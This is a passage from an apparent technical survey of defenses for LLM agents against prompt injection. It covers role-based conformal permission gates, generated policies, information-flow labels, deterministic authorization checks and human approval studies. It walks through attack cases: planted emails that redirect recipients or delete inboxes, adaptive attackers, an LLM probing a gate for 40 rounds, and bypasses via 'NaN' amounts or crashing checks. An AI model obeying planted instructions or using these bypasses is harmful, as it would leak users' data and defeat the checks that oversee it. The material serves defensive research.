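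Rahman and colleagues call each argument a field and give it a role. A target determines where an action goes, a credential determines whose authority it uses, a command determines what runs, and content is material such as an email's body. They add the roles selector and control for one of their benchmarks. Here, a field is corrupted if untrusted text has changed its value against the user's intent, and a violation is a corrupted field that the gate allows.

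Let $p_r$ be the share of all fields that have role $r$, and let $V(r)$ be the share of those fields that are violations. The overall violation rate is

$$\overline V=\sum_r p_rV(r).$$

No term in this sum is negative, so $p_rV(r)\le\overline V$ and $V(r)\le\overline V/p_r$. Targets made up about 12% of the fields in Rahman and colleagues' data, so an overall budget of 1% allows a violation rate of up to $1\%/0.12$, or about 8%, among targets. If all ten violations allowed in a sample of 1,000 fields fall among the 120 targets, one payment or email in twelve goes to the wrong place while the gate stays within its budget.

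To guarantee a 1% rate for targets, the operator would have to cut the overall budget to 0.12%, and the gate would then block far more harmless text. Rahman and colleagues proved that a gate calibrated only on overall losses can't avoid this. They constructed two kinds of traffic with identical scores and overall losses. The violations are all in content fields in the first kind and all in targets in the second. The gate can't distinguish the two, so it has to be strict enough for the second, dangerous kind even when it faces the first, harmless kind.

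The problem also appeared in their experiments. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions, a gate with an overall budget of 10% allowed violations in 10.5% of targets. On InjecAgent, a similar benchmark, the overall violation rate was only 2.9%, but the gate allowed every attacked target. Giving riskier fields more weight in a single budget did not solve the problem. Across six models, every weighting they tried exceeded a 1% target budget on at least one model, and the worst reached 21.2%.

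Averaging over time can also hide errors. Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARB*, calibrated a gate on the share of an agent's actions that were harmful. A run of 50 actions with one leak has a harmful-action rate of only 2%, but the leak has still happened. On recorded AgentDojo runs from two models, this gate kept the harmful-action rate within budget. But at three of the four budgets they highlight, harm occurred in the same share of runs as with no gate, 13.3% in two cases and 22.5% in the third. Yu and colleagues instead count whether any harm occurs in a run before the gate stops the run. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, also calibrate on whole runs, because an answer can look fine when it rests on a wrong document or a faulty tool result.

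### A separate threshold for each role

Rahman and colleagues' solution is to calibrate each role separately. They first score how strongly untrusted text seems to have influenced each field. If $u$ is the untrusted text the agent has read, $t$ is the user's request, and $x$ is the field's value, the score is

$$s(x)=\operatorname{sim}(x,u)-\operatorname{sim}(x,t),$$

rescaled to run from 0 to 1, where $\operatorname{sim}$ measures textual similarity. The gate then applies the calibration rule to the $n_r$ labeled fields of role $r$, with that role's own budget $\alpha(r)$:

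$$\hat\tau(r)=\sup\left\{\tau:\ \frac{1+\sum_{i=1}^{n_r}L_r(x_i;\tau)}{n_r+1}\le\alpha(r)\right\}.$$

Here $L_r(x_i;\tau)$ is 1 if field $x_i$ is corrupted and has a score of at most $\tau$. At run time, the gate compares each field's score with the threshold for its role. If a field fails, the gate restores a trusted value if it has one. Otherwise it rejects the call or refers it to a person.

Suppose the office assistant is about to email the client contact file to a colleague, but a planted message has replaced the colleague's address with an outsider's. The new address gets a high score because it appears in the planted message but not in the user's request. If the request contained the colleague's address, the gate can restore it and send the email. The email's body can have the same score and still pass, because the operator can set a much looser error budget for content.

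The gate may block a correct value when a user asks the agent to pay the account printed on a supplier's invoice, or to reply to an address in a message, because the value appears only in untrusted text. The score is based on textual similarity, which shows where a value probably came from but not whether the user wanted the agent to take it from there.

### How many labeled cases a budget needs

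Even if the calibration data contain no violations, the corrected error rate is $1/(n_r+1)$. This is the certifiability floor, the smallest budget that the data can support. A 1% budget needs at least 99 labeled fields.

Rahman and colleagues had between 145 and 531 labeled target fields per model, which put the floor on the error budget at 0.2% to 0.7%. A 1% budget was therefore possible, but it allowed few errors in the calibration data. With 145 fields, the threshold can't let through any corrupted field, so the lowest-scoring corrupted field determines the threshold. With 531, it can let through up to four.

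Credentials were much rarer. There were at most 22 in any calibration set and sometimes none, so the average floor ranged from 6.7% to 63.6% depending on the model. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands, which lowered the floor to between 0.14% and 0.49% and made a small budget possible. The gate then allowed no corrupted credentials in their tests. However, a 1% guarantee for the pool still permits a higher violation rate among credentials, which is the problem that separate roles were meant to solve. If credentials made up 5% of the pool, up to 20% of them could be violations.

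An operator who wants confidence in one particular calibration needs more data. Rahman and colleagues use the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound for this. If the true violation rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no violations in $n$ independent cases would be $0.99^n$, which falls below 5% at $n=299$. The operator therefore needs about 300 error-free cases to certify a rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, or 473 cases if one is a violation. The ordinary rule accepts a 1% budget after 99 error-free cases, but the exact bound then certifies only a rate of at most about 3%.

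Certifying several groups at once takes still more data. To be 95% confident about two groups together, Rahman and colleagues' method allows a 2.5% chance of error for each, which raises the requirement to 368 error-free cases per group. Combining the data from all six models gave them only about 91 credentials, enough to certify an error rate of about 3%.

### Results on recorded attacks

Rahman and colleagues tested the method on recorded runs of six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. AgentDojo covers banking, office work, Slack and travel. The researchers randomly split the recordings into calibration and test sets 20 times and calculated what each gate would have done. The comparison below includes simplified versions of three published defenses: one that blocks whole calls, one that relies on source labels, and one that applies a fixed threshold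 to each argument.

| Defense | Successful attacks | Harmless fields changed or blocked | Tasks completed when rejecting calls | Tasks completed when restoring trusted values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0% | 35.1% | 35.1% |
| Whole-call blocking | 1.0% | 44.8% | 22.0% | 27.2% |
| Source labels | 2.1% | 30.4% | 22.2% | 27.5% |
| Per-argument threshold | 2.1% | 6.6% | 27.2% | 32.3% |
| One conformal budget | 6.0% | 16.4% | 27.4% | 35.0% |
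| Conformal budget per role | 0% | 30.6% | 9.9% | 25.2% |

The role-based gate stopped every attack, but it interfered with almost a third of harmless fields. When it rejected calls outright, the agents completed only 9.9% of tasks, compared with 35.1% without any defense. Restoring trusted values instead raised this to 25.2%, but that works only for fields that have a trusted value.

The simpler per-argument threshold may be the better choice for many operators. The role-based gate prevented about two more successful attacks per 100 attacked runs than the threshold did, but the agent completed about seven fewer tasks per 100 runs, even when the gate restored values. If every run is under attack, the role-based gate is worthwhile when a successful attack is more than about 3.4 times as bad as a failed task. If only one run in 1,000 is under attack and the gate disrupts ordinary runs as often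 as attacked ones, a successful attack would have to be about 3,400 times as bad. That might be true of bank transfers but is unlikely for calendar entries.

The role-based gate was the most reliable at staying within its error budget when conditions changed. Rahman and colleagues froze its thresholds and tested it in eight conditions with different attacks or models, using a 2% budget for targets. It stayed within budget in all eight conditions across all 20 random splits. The per-argument threshold did so in 61% of cases on average, and the source labels in 48%.

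Separate thresholds for each role explain most of this advantage, since fixed role thresholds chosen without the conformal correction also complied in every case. The correction raised compliance from 89.4% to 97.5% when the researchers recalibrated on data from the new conditions. It also helped when they calibrated on three of AgentDojo's four areas and tested on the fourth, which had unfamiliar tools. In that test, the conformal gate complied in all 24 combinations of model and area, compared with 19 for the fixed role thresholds, but it interfered with 42.2% of harmless fields.

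### How a weak score can meet the budget

The similarity score is a mediocre detector. It ranks a random corrupted target above a random clean one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Rahman and colleagues also tested a score computed from the attacker's own text, which no real gate would have, and it ranked such pairs correctly 93% of the time. With either score and a 2% budget, the average violation rate for targets was at most 0.3% for every model.

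A weak score can meet the budget because calibration makes the gate stricter. Suppose half of all fields are corrupted and the scores are random. If the gate allows 4% of fields, half of those will be corrupted, which gives a violation rate of 2%. The gate meets a 2% budget, but it also blocks 96% of harmless fields. The guarantee doesn't limit how much useful work the gate prevents.

A gate can meet its error budget and still interfere with most harmless fields, as happened with attacks that avoid copying text. When Rahman and colleagues removed the attacker's exact wording from the text available to the score, a score based on overlapping text ranked only 39% of pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. A simpler threshold carried over from ordinary attacks then allowed an average violation rate of 4.8%, and 60% in the worst case. The recalibrated role-based gate kept the rate to 0.04%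 but interfered with 84% of harmless fields. A score that compared short runs of characters ranked 70% of pairs correctly when the attacker disguised the text, and reduced the interference to 64%. An operator should therefore check the false-block rate before trusting a gate that meets its budget.

### Attackers and changed conditions

All these guarantees depend on exchangeability, which an attacker can break by changing tactics after calibration. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) tested the effect of such a change on prediction sets for multiple-choice questions. They calibrated four small language models answering alone, then showed them invented messages in which other models all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90% to 74%, although the questions were the same.

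Coverage fell further than average, from 87% to 47%, on the questions for which the models' confidence had only just been high enough for the set to include the right answer. Attackers can exploit this without knowing the right answers. In another test, Hu and Su simulated an attacker who targeted the 10% of questions on which the models were least confident. Coverage on those questions fell by 40 percentage points, but overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%, so an operator who watched the average might not notice. A permission gate could have the same problem if planted messages claim that several managers have already approved a payment.

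Rahman and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker, who chose whichever successful planted instruction was hardest to detect, using attack types absent from the calibration data. The role-based gate still allowed no violations in targets, while the simpler threshold allowed 3.6% to 6.5%. This is encouraging, but the attacker could choose only among existing candidates and could not use a model's internal calculations to optimize new ones. The original guarantee also no longer applied, so the result describes only the attacks tested.

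A frozen threshold's expected violation rate is at most $\alpha(r)+d$, where $d$ is the total variation distance between the calibration cases and the new cases. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. With a 1% budget and a distance of 0.1, the bound is 11%, which is too high to be useful for payments. Actual errors can grow much more slowly than the bound. When Rahman and colleagues added noise to the scores, fixed role thresholds exceeded a 2% budget only after the distance reached about 0.41.

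A change in the mix of inputs is easier to correct. If payment apps make up 10% of the calibration cases but 30% of current use, the operator can give each payment case three times the weight. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that a weighted version of the rule works when only the mix of inputs changes and the operator knows the right weights. CORA estimates these weights from how often people use each app, but Feng and colleagues don't claim that this fully restores the guarantee. Weighting can't correct the failure Hu and Su found, because the questions stayed the same and only the models' scores for the answers changed.

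After a change of that kind, the operator needs about 300 newly labeled fields to certify a 1% rate with 95% confidence again, even if none of them is a violation. For each field, someone has to decide whether untrusted text changed the value against the user's intent. No one can label a new attack until it appears, so the guarantee always comes too late to protect its first victims.

### What the budget counts

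Even when exchangeability holds, the number of labeled fields can exaggerate the amount of evidence. If an operator labels 300 recipients from 30 emails, and an attack always changes either all of an email's recipients or none, there are only 30 independent cases. If none of them is a violation, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 9.5%, whereas 300 independent cases would lower that bound to 1%. Rahman and colleagues recommend counting each episode once if it contains several fields with the same role. They count every field in their main results, but no episode in their data had more than one attacked field per role, so the problem affected only the number of harmless fields.

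As with context sets, an error budget over all cases limits the miss rate only loosely when attacks are rare. In the benchmark, 85% to 94% of targets were under attack, so the violation rate among all targets was almost the same as the rate among attacked ones. In ordinary use, the two rates could differ greatly.

Calibrating on attacks alone avoids this problem. *Conf-Guard* (2026) does this to detect conversations in which someone tries to talk a model out of its safety rules. Its guarantee still assumes that future attackers resemble those in the data, as they would if both were drawn at random from the same pool of people. A permission gate calibrated this way would need all 300 of its labeled cases to be attacks.

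An error budget per field is also looser than the same budget per call. If a call has three high-risk fields, each with a violation rate of 1%, up to 3% of calls could contain a violation. Assigning the wrong roles to fields weakens the protection further. When Rahman and colleagues gave 10% of fields the wrong role, the violation rate for targets was 1.9%, and when they gave 30% the wrong role, it was 4.5%.

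The guarantee doesn't cover harms that involve no corrupted field, such as when an agent chooses the wrong tool, omits a necessary action or makes calls in a harmful order. It also doesn't cover leaks through low-risk fields or leaks that build up over several calls, as when an agent copies part of a private certificate into a note and later emails the note outside the organization.

Yu and colleagues built a gate for such leaks that links an email to earlier actions through shared identifiers or copied text. Their calibration counts the leak against the whole run. The gate can miss the connection if the agent paraphrases the certificate. Yu and colleagues, like Rahman and colleagues, replayed recorded runs, so neither experiment shows what an agent would do after the gate stopped it, such as trying to send the same data another way.

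## Writing the judgment into fixed rules before the agent acts

Even with a calibrated threshold, the gate still makes an uncertain judgment when the agent acts, often just after the agent has read text that an attacker could have written. In several designs, a person or a model instead decides in advance what the agent may do, and ordinary code applies those rules to each tool call. Planted text can't change how the code applies the rules, but the rules may be wrong, and someone still has to supply the facts they depend on.

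### A policy for each task

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system that writes a new policy for every request. A language model called the policy generator writes the policy from the user's request, the tools' documentation and whatever context the developer has chosen to trust. In the prototype, that context is mostly usernames, email addresses, and file and folder names. The generator never receives the text of emails or files. The agent doing the work can read all of that text but can't change the policy.

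In a talk on the paper, Tsai and Bagdasarian gave an example in which a user, Alice, asks an agent to forward unread emails about urgent vulnerabilities to the engineer on call. The generator's policy includes these rules:

| Tool | Allowed? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Send email | Yes | Sender contains "alice", recipient contains "@work.com", subject contains "urgent" |
| Delete email | No | None |
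| Create folder | No | None |

Suppose one of the unread emails tells the agent to delete the whole inbox, and the agent tries to. Before the call runs, a short Python function looks up the delete tool, finds that the policy forbids it, and returns a denial with the generator's reason, which is that this task involves no deletion. The agent can then try something else. If its commands keep failing, it abandons the task after ten failures.

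Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge two limits, and both affect Alice's policy. First, the generator may misjudge the user's wishes, social norms or the actions a task requires. Alice authorized one recipient, but the policy lets the agent forward emails to anyone at her company. Second, the generator is allowed only limited context. It had a list of addresses but nothing showing who was on call, so it couldn't have named the engineer. For the same reason, it can't predict which actions to allow when a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email.

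The policy also has a mistake that a reviewer could easily miss. The generator's stated reason is that the recipient must be on the list of work addresses, but the condition only checks that the address contains "@work.com", so it would accept `thief@work.com.example.net`. Conseca relies on experts to check that reasons and conditions match.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested the prototype on 20 file and email tasks. The agent averaged 14.0 completed tasks without a policy and 12.0 with Conseca. They also planted an email asking for messages about urgent vulnerabilities to be forwarded to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. This was only one attack, and Alice's policy would have allowed it if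 the forwarded email had "urgent" in its subject.

### Policies that change when regenerated

A model may write different policies from the same input. In *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) repeatedly generated policies for the same software functions and compared them. They set the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero. The policies' overall similarity was still only about 0.76. Their structure was more consistent (0.91) than their meaning (0.60).

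These figures suggest that testing one generated policy provides little evidence about the next one. They aren't error rates, though, since two different policies can both be acceptable. They also compare policies for a function, such as sending an email, rather than for a particular user's task.

Gong and colleagues' own system, CSAgent, generates policies while developers are building an application, so every user gets the same reviewed policies. Each function has separate rules for each purpose the developers foresee. In one example, an agent cleaning up temporary files may delete only old files in temporary folders, while an agent removing a specific file may delete only one that the user named. In tests, CSAgent blocked more than 99.36% of attacks and reduced the agents' usefulness by 9.33%. However, a model still has to decide which purpose the user's request matches when the agent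 runs, and if it chooses the wrong one, the code will enforce the wrong rules.

### Labels that travel with data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them before the data can affect an action or leave the system. An integrity label records whether the data came from a trusted source, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. If an agent combines several items, the result is untrusted if any of them is untrusted, and only people who may read all of them may read it. If item $i$ has permitted readers $R_i$, the agent may send the result to a set of recipients $A$ only if

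$$A\subseteq\bigcap_i R_i.$$

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an assistant that handles Alex's unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't authorized to see the figures, has asked about them. Only Alex and Priya may read Priya's email, and only Alex and Marco may read Marco's. Once the assistant has read both, only Alex may read what it writes, so the code blocks any unapproved reply to Marco without needing to recognize sales figures in it.

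CaMeL and FIDES both use such labels and follow what *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) calls the Dual LLM pattern, in which the model that plans the task doesn't read untrusted data. In CaMeL, as Tsai and Bagdasarian describe it, that model writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks values from untrusted sources, and allows or denies each call. A planted email can change the data the program handles, but it can't redirect the program's steps, according to *Agent libOS* (2026).

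*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIDES, which plans one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. Suppose a user asks the agent to create a calendar event if any of three emails contains a meeting request. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and may answer only "yes" or "no". The planning model uses that answer to decide whether to create the event. The second model then puts the meeting's details in another variable, which FIDES passes to the calendar tool. A planted email could still put an unwanted meeting on the calendar, but it would have difficulty making the agent send a payment.

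Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent that read everything directly, and none succeeded against FIDES with its checks on. The checks also stopped every attack on the basic agent, but in most areas they made it much less useful. These are the shares of tasks that the agents completed when there was no attack:

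| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The perfect security result depends heavily on the labels. AgentDojo doesn't supply any, so Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. An operator can't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

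Many of the lost banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules block by design. Better designs can recover some of the lost work. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a system that lets a model use tools after reading untrusted data, subject to label checks. The system completed roughly twice as many of the 21 Slack tasks as CaMeL.

The checks also can't assess the agent's reasoning. In one banking task, the user asked FIDES to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent called a transaction suspicious because the amount was high, without reading the untrusted description, and changed the password. The checks allowed the change because the agent had used only trusted data.

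### When labels block too much

Labels become more restrictive as an agent reads more. After Alex's assistant has read the emails from Priya and Marco, the rule prevents it from replying to either of them without approval, even about lunch. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), no one yet knows how to track labels through a language model, so for now the model's output has to carry the labels of everything it read.

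Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how sensitive labels spread when several agents share a task. Labels spread most when messages went through a central agent. With 20 tool calls, four of them sensitive, this layout raised the share of calls affected by a sensitive label by about five percentage points compared with direct communication. Dividing the work among more agents reduced the spread but could greatly increase the number of connections to monitor. Labels still spread when agents communicated directly, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a way to relax labels.

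*APPA* (2026) describes one option, in which temporary copies of an agent read restricted data and return only limited results, leaving the original agent's labels unchanged. It reports 64.2% to 91% utility and no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs.

A system can also decide whether a particular output is safe to release, but this brings back the uncertain judgment. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate model compares the proposed output with the protected records and labels it "safe" or "blocked". This is a narrower decision than whether to permit the whole task, but the model can still get it wrong. *GIF* (2026) instead estimates how strongly each input influenced the output, then uses a threshold or another model to decide whether to allow the action.

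### Authorization checks without a model

ScopeGate, which blocked the redirected payout in Mellafe Zuvic's demonstration, uses no model. It checks that the tool is on the operator's list, that restricted arguments have approved values, and that payments don't exceed a limit. Some calls must also carry a key that guards against accidental repetition. ScopeGate denies a call if it fails any check or if a check crashes.

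Mellafe Zuvic tried 48 ways around these checks, such as adding invisible characters to names, and none worked. A language model then spent 40 rounds trying to get past ScopeGate, learning the reason for each denial, and all 29 of its unauthorized attempts failed. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in the main test for false blocks. Ten calls are too few to rule out frequent false blocks, since a gate that wrongly denied a quarter of legitimate calls would still allow ten in a row about 6% of the time.

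These tests show that the code enforced its lists, but not that an operator's lists would be correct or complete. Deterministic code can also have bugs. An earlier version of ScopeGate accepted a payment whose amount was "NaN" (a value meaning "not a number") because it got past a simple comparison with the limit.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) measured how similar checks affect useful work in simulated airline customer service. The tools would carry out any correctly formatted request, even one that airline policy forbade. In 78% of the observed failures, the database ended up wrong but no tool reported an error.

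They added four checks that compared each proposed change with the database. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat of the experiment found almost the same improvement. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they didn't repeat that test. An audit of the blocked calls found large differences between the checks:

| What the check required | Calls blocked | Correct blocks |
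|---|---|---|
| The reservation is eligible for cancellation | 161 | 161 |
| The agent has read the record it wants to change | 90 | 70 |
| The baggage change follows the allowance rules | 42 | 2 |
| The number of passengers stays the same | 9 | 9 |

The cancellation check accounted for almost all of the improvement. It was particularly useful when a customer lied about a booking, because it used the database record instead of what the customer said. The baggage check was also deterministic, but 95% of its blocks were wrong. Reddy and colleagues used the same tasks to write and test the checks, so the checks may work less well on new tasks.

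Blocking a bad call also doesn't ensure that the agent finds a good one. In one task, the same check kept blocking the agent, which failed all five attempts. Even the perfect gate in SudoBench left more than a third of pairs unsolved for similar reasons.

Unlike ScopeGate, Reddy and colleagues' gate allows a call if the check crashes. They chose this so that faulty checks wouldn't block legitimate work, which is reasonable when a wrong permission does little harm. It would be dangerous for payments, because an attacker could bypass the check by finding an argument that crashes it.

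### The decisions that remain

Someone has to label data before code can act on the labels. Microsoft and GitHub label content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private repositories as private and trusted. This is a practical default, but a private repository can contain text that an employee copied from a malicious website. In the experimental version of FIDES that Microsoft released in May 2026, data from an unlabeled tool counts as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets a label weakens both protections. In *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), Microsoft asks users whether unlabeled tools should count as untrusted instead.

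More detailed rules require more work. *SPA* (2026) points out that when each tool has its own policy, security depends on every policy being correct and complete. To connect a new tool server to Microsoft's experimental gateway, a developer has to describe each tool's output, write a function that labels its results, and write or choose its policy.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a system that can let an agent read a calendar for June but not July, or read events without creating them. The system doesn't determine which permissions a task should have. Developers also have to specify which permission each operation needs, and a mistake can block legitimate access or allow unauthorized access. Even a correct permission may be too broad. If a user grants permission so that an agent can change one event on a certain day, the agent could later use the same permission to delete another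 event that day.

### Smaller capabilities and open-ended tasks

Mellafe Zuvic argues that a model must never write authorization rules, even in advance, because whatever corrupts the agent's proposed call could also corrupt its permissions. Conseca partly addresses this objection by keeping untrusted text away from the policy generator. But isolation doesn't help if the generator misinterprets the user or was tampered with during training.

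Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, proposes to "make the agent's capability smaller, so there is less to judge". The owner of a recurring job approves a template listing the permissions the job needs. Each run gets only the listed permissions that the person or system starting it also has. Permissions can shrink during a run but never grow.

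In Silverlock's example, a finance agent compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers every night and posts a summary. It can also contact the processor's support team. Before the agent sees the report, the software removes its access to the processor and to support, leaving only the ledgers and the summary. The agent then reads a planted note in a ledger with instructions to attach the full account history to a support case. The call to support fails because the agent no longer has permission to make it. The agent can't leak the history through the summary either, because the summary contains only a status and numerical totals and always goes to the same finance channel.

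No one had to estimate whether the note was genuine. The agent might still post a wrong total, but it can't send customer records to support. In the expected-cost rule, the restrictions reduce $L$, the loss from a wrong permission, without requiring a better estimate of its probability. Silverlock acknowledges that broad restrictions will also block harmless work, and that access control remains unsolved for an agent shared by people with different permissions.

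Tsai and Bagdasarian object that fixed rules can't anticipate everything people ask a general assistant to do. Whether an agent should delete an email, for example, depends on the email's content, the user's goal and whether the account is personal or for work. In their experiment, the agent completed none of the 20 tasks under a fixed policy that blocked every change. It completed 12.2 under one that allowed everything except deletion, about as many as with Conseca, but that policy failed to stop the inappropriate forwarding. But both fixed policies were crude, and a template written for each task would probably have done better.

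The disagreement therefore depends largely on how often tasks recur. A company can write a careful template for a reconciliation that runs every night, but not for every request an office assistant might receive. For one-off requests, a generated policy is more practical, and fixed rules can limit the damage if it is wrong. For example, an operator could forbid emailing client files outside the company and let the generator add restrictions but not remove any. If the generator misunderstood a request, it might block a useful email or permit an inappropriate internal one, but it couldn't authorize sending client files to an outsider.

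### Matching facts to designs

The most suitable design depends on where the deciding fact comes from:

| Fact | Source | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a payee is approved or a booking is refundable | Operator's lists and databases | Authorization check in code |
| Who sent a message or may read a file | Login records and file permissions | Information-flow labels |
| What a recurring job requires | Template approved by the job's owner | Small, fixed capabilities |
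| What an unusual request covers | User's own instructions | Generated policy within fixed limits |

Authorization checks and information-flow labels can cover most of the decision about the client contact file, because company records already contain the requester's role, the file's classification and the sender's identity.

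## Asking a person, narrowing the action or making it reversible

When company records leave doubt about a permission, most deployed gates refer the request to a person. The expected-cost rule assumed that this person always answers correctly, but in recent studies people approved many of the requests they should have refused. A gate therefore also needs ways to limit the harm from a wrong permission, such as allowing only a draft or running a command so that its effects can be undone.

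### How carefully people review requests

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, report that users of the command-line version of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, approved 97.1% of requests in a one-week sample. In the same week, 13.4% of sessions started with approvals switched off.

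These rates don't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if only 3% were bad. Claude Code users do reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Measuring attention requires planting a request that the reviewer should refuse.

Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands when asked for permission, using 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Claude Code's automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

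Testers also added little protection where the checker failed. They refused six of the 116 commands it allowed (about 5%) and about 15% of those it blocked.

The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. They also knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic ran the study on its own product and published it to explain why the automated checker was becoming the default. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

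Two studies from outside the company found more attentive reviewers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. They would probably block a smaller share in a real deployment, because the study's prompts described each action in plain language and bad requests were far more common than in ordinary use.

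Yan also tested a design in which a model reviewed each action and sent doubtful ones to the user. The model flagged all seven excessive actions, but people approved them 46.1% of the time. In a third design, people wrote their own rules for categories such as spending and deleting, with each rule set to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and later approved 66.8% of the excessive actions that those rules sent to them.

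That third group saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for people who were asked to approve every action, yet approved a larger share of the bad requests. Showing people fewer prompts therefore doesn't guarantee that they pay closer attention. The comparison is imperfect, because each person's rules determined which requests they saw and Yan recruited some of this group later.

What the approval prompt shows also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. A planted note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and ask for permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the filename looks harmless, so the prompt alone gives no reason to refuse.

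They showed 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt, with these results:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's restriction and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

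The consequence prompt stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and it included links to the events that showed this. Most of the improvement came from providing more information. Organizing that information may have helped further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points was compatible with no effect. Half of the requests were unsafe, which again makes the task easier than watching for one bad request among hundreds.

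### The cost of a fallible reviewer

Suppose a reviewer refuses a share $d$ of unauthorized actions and a share $r$ of authorized ones. With the earlier notation, the expected loss from asking becomes

$$a+p(1-d)L+(1-p)rB.$$

The middle term is the harm from bad actions the reviewer approves, and the last is the loss from good actions the reviewer refuses. The contact-file example used $L=1000$, $B=10$ and $a=1$.

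For Anthropic's testers, $d$ is 0.136. If they never refuse a good action, $r$ is zero and asking has an expected loss of $1+864p$. Asking is better than allowing the email when $p$ exceeds $1/136$, and better than blocking it when $p$ is below $9/874$. It is therefore the best choice only when $p$ is between about 0.007 and 0.010. With a perfect reviewer, the range was 0.001 to 0.9.

| Reviewer | Bad actions refused | Good actions refused | When asking is best |
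|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0.1% to 90% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence prompt | 75.8% | 14.2% | 0.3% to 3.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 0.4% to 1.5% |
| Anthropic's testers, average | 13.6% | 0% (assumed) | 0.7% to 1.0% |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 prompts | 5% | 0% (assumed) | Never |

These ranges assume that the burden of asking, $a$, is the same for every prompt. The consequence prompt took about twice as long as the short description, but even if that doubles $a$, asking is still best between about 0.5% and 2.6%.

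When $r$ is zero, asking can be worthwhile only if $a<dLB/(L+B)$, which here means the reviewer must refuse more than about 10% of the unauthorized emails. Testers who had already seen 50 prompts fell below that level.

The change matters most for actions that are probably unauthorized. The contractor's request had a 51% chance of being unauthorized, and under the original rule the gate would have asked about it. With a reviewer like the average tester, the expected loss is about 442 for asking and 4.9 for blocking. Asking would be better only if the reviewer refused more than 99.2% of such emails. The gate should block the email unless it can look up the missing fact or ask someone who reliably knows it.

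Even the 0.7% to 1.0% range is too narrow to use in practice, because few estimators can distinguish a 0.6% risk from a 0.8% risk. With a weak reviewer, the choice is effectively between allowing and blocking the action, and asking the reviewer adds an interruption without much protection.

### Asking about the deciding fact

A gate should rarely send a person a question, and the question should be about the fact that decides the case. Suppose the contact file is confidential and the message is genuine, but the gate can't determine whether the requester is an employee or a contractor. "Is this person an employee?" is a better question than "Allow this email?" because the reviewer has to supply the missing fact instead of just clicking "allow". The studies above all tested requests for approval, so the advantage of a factual question is plausible but unproven.

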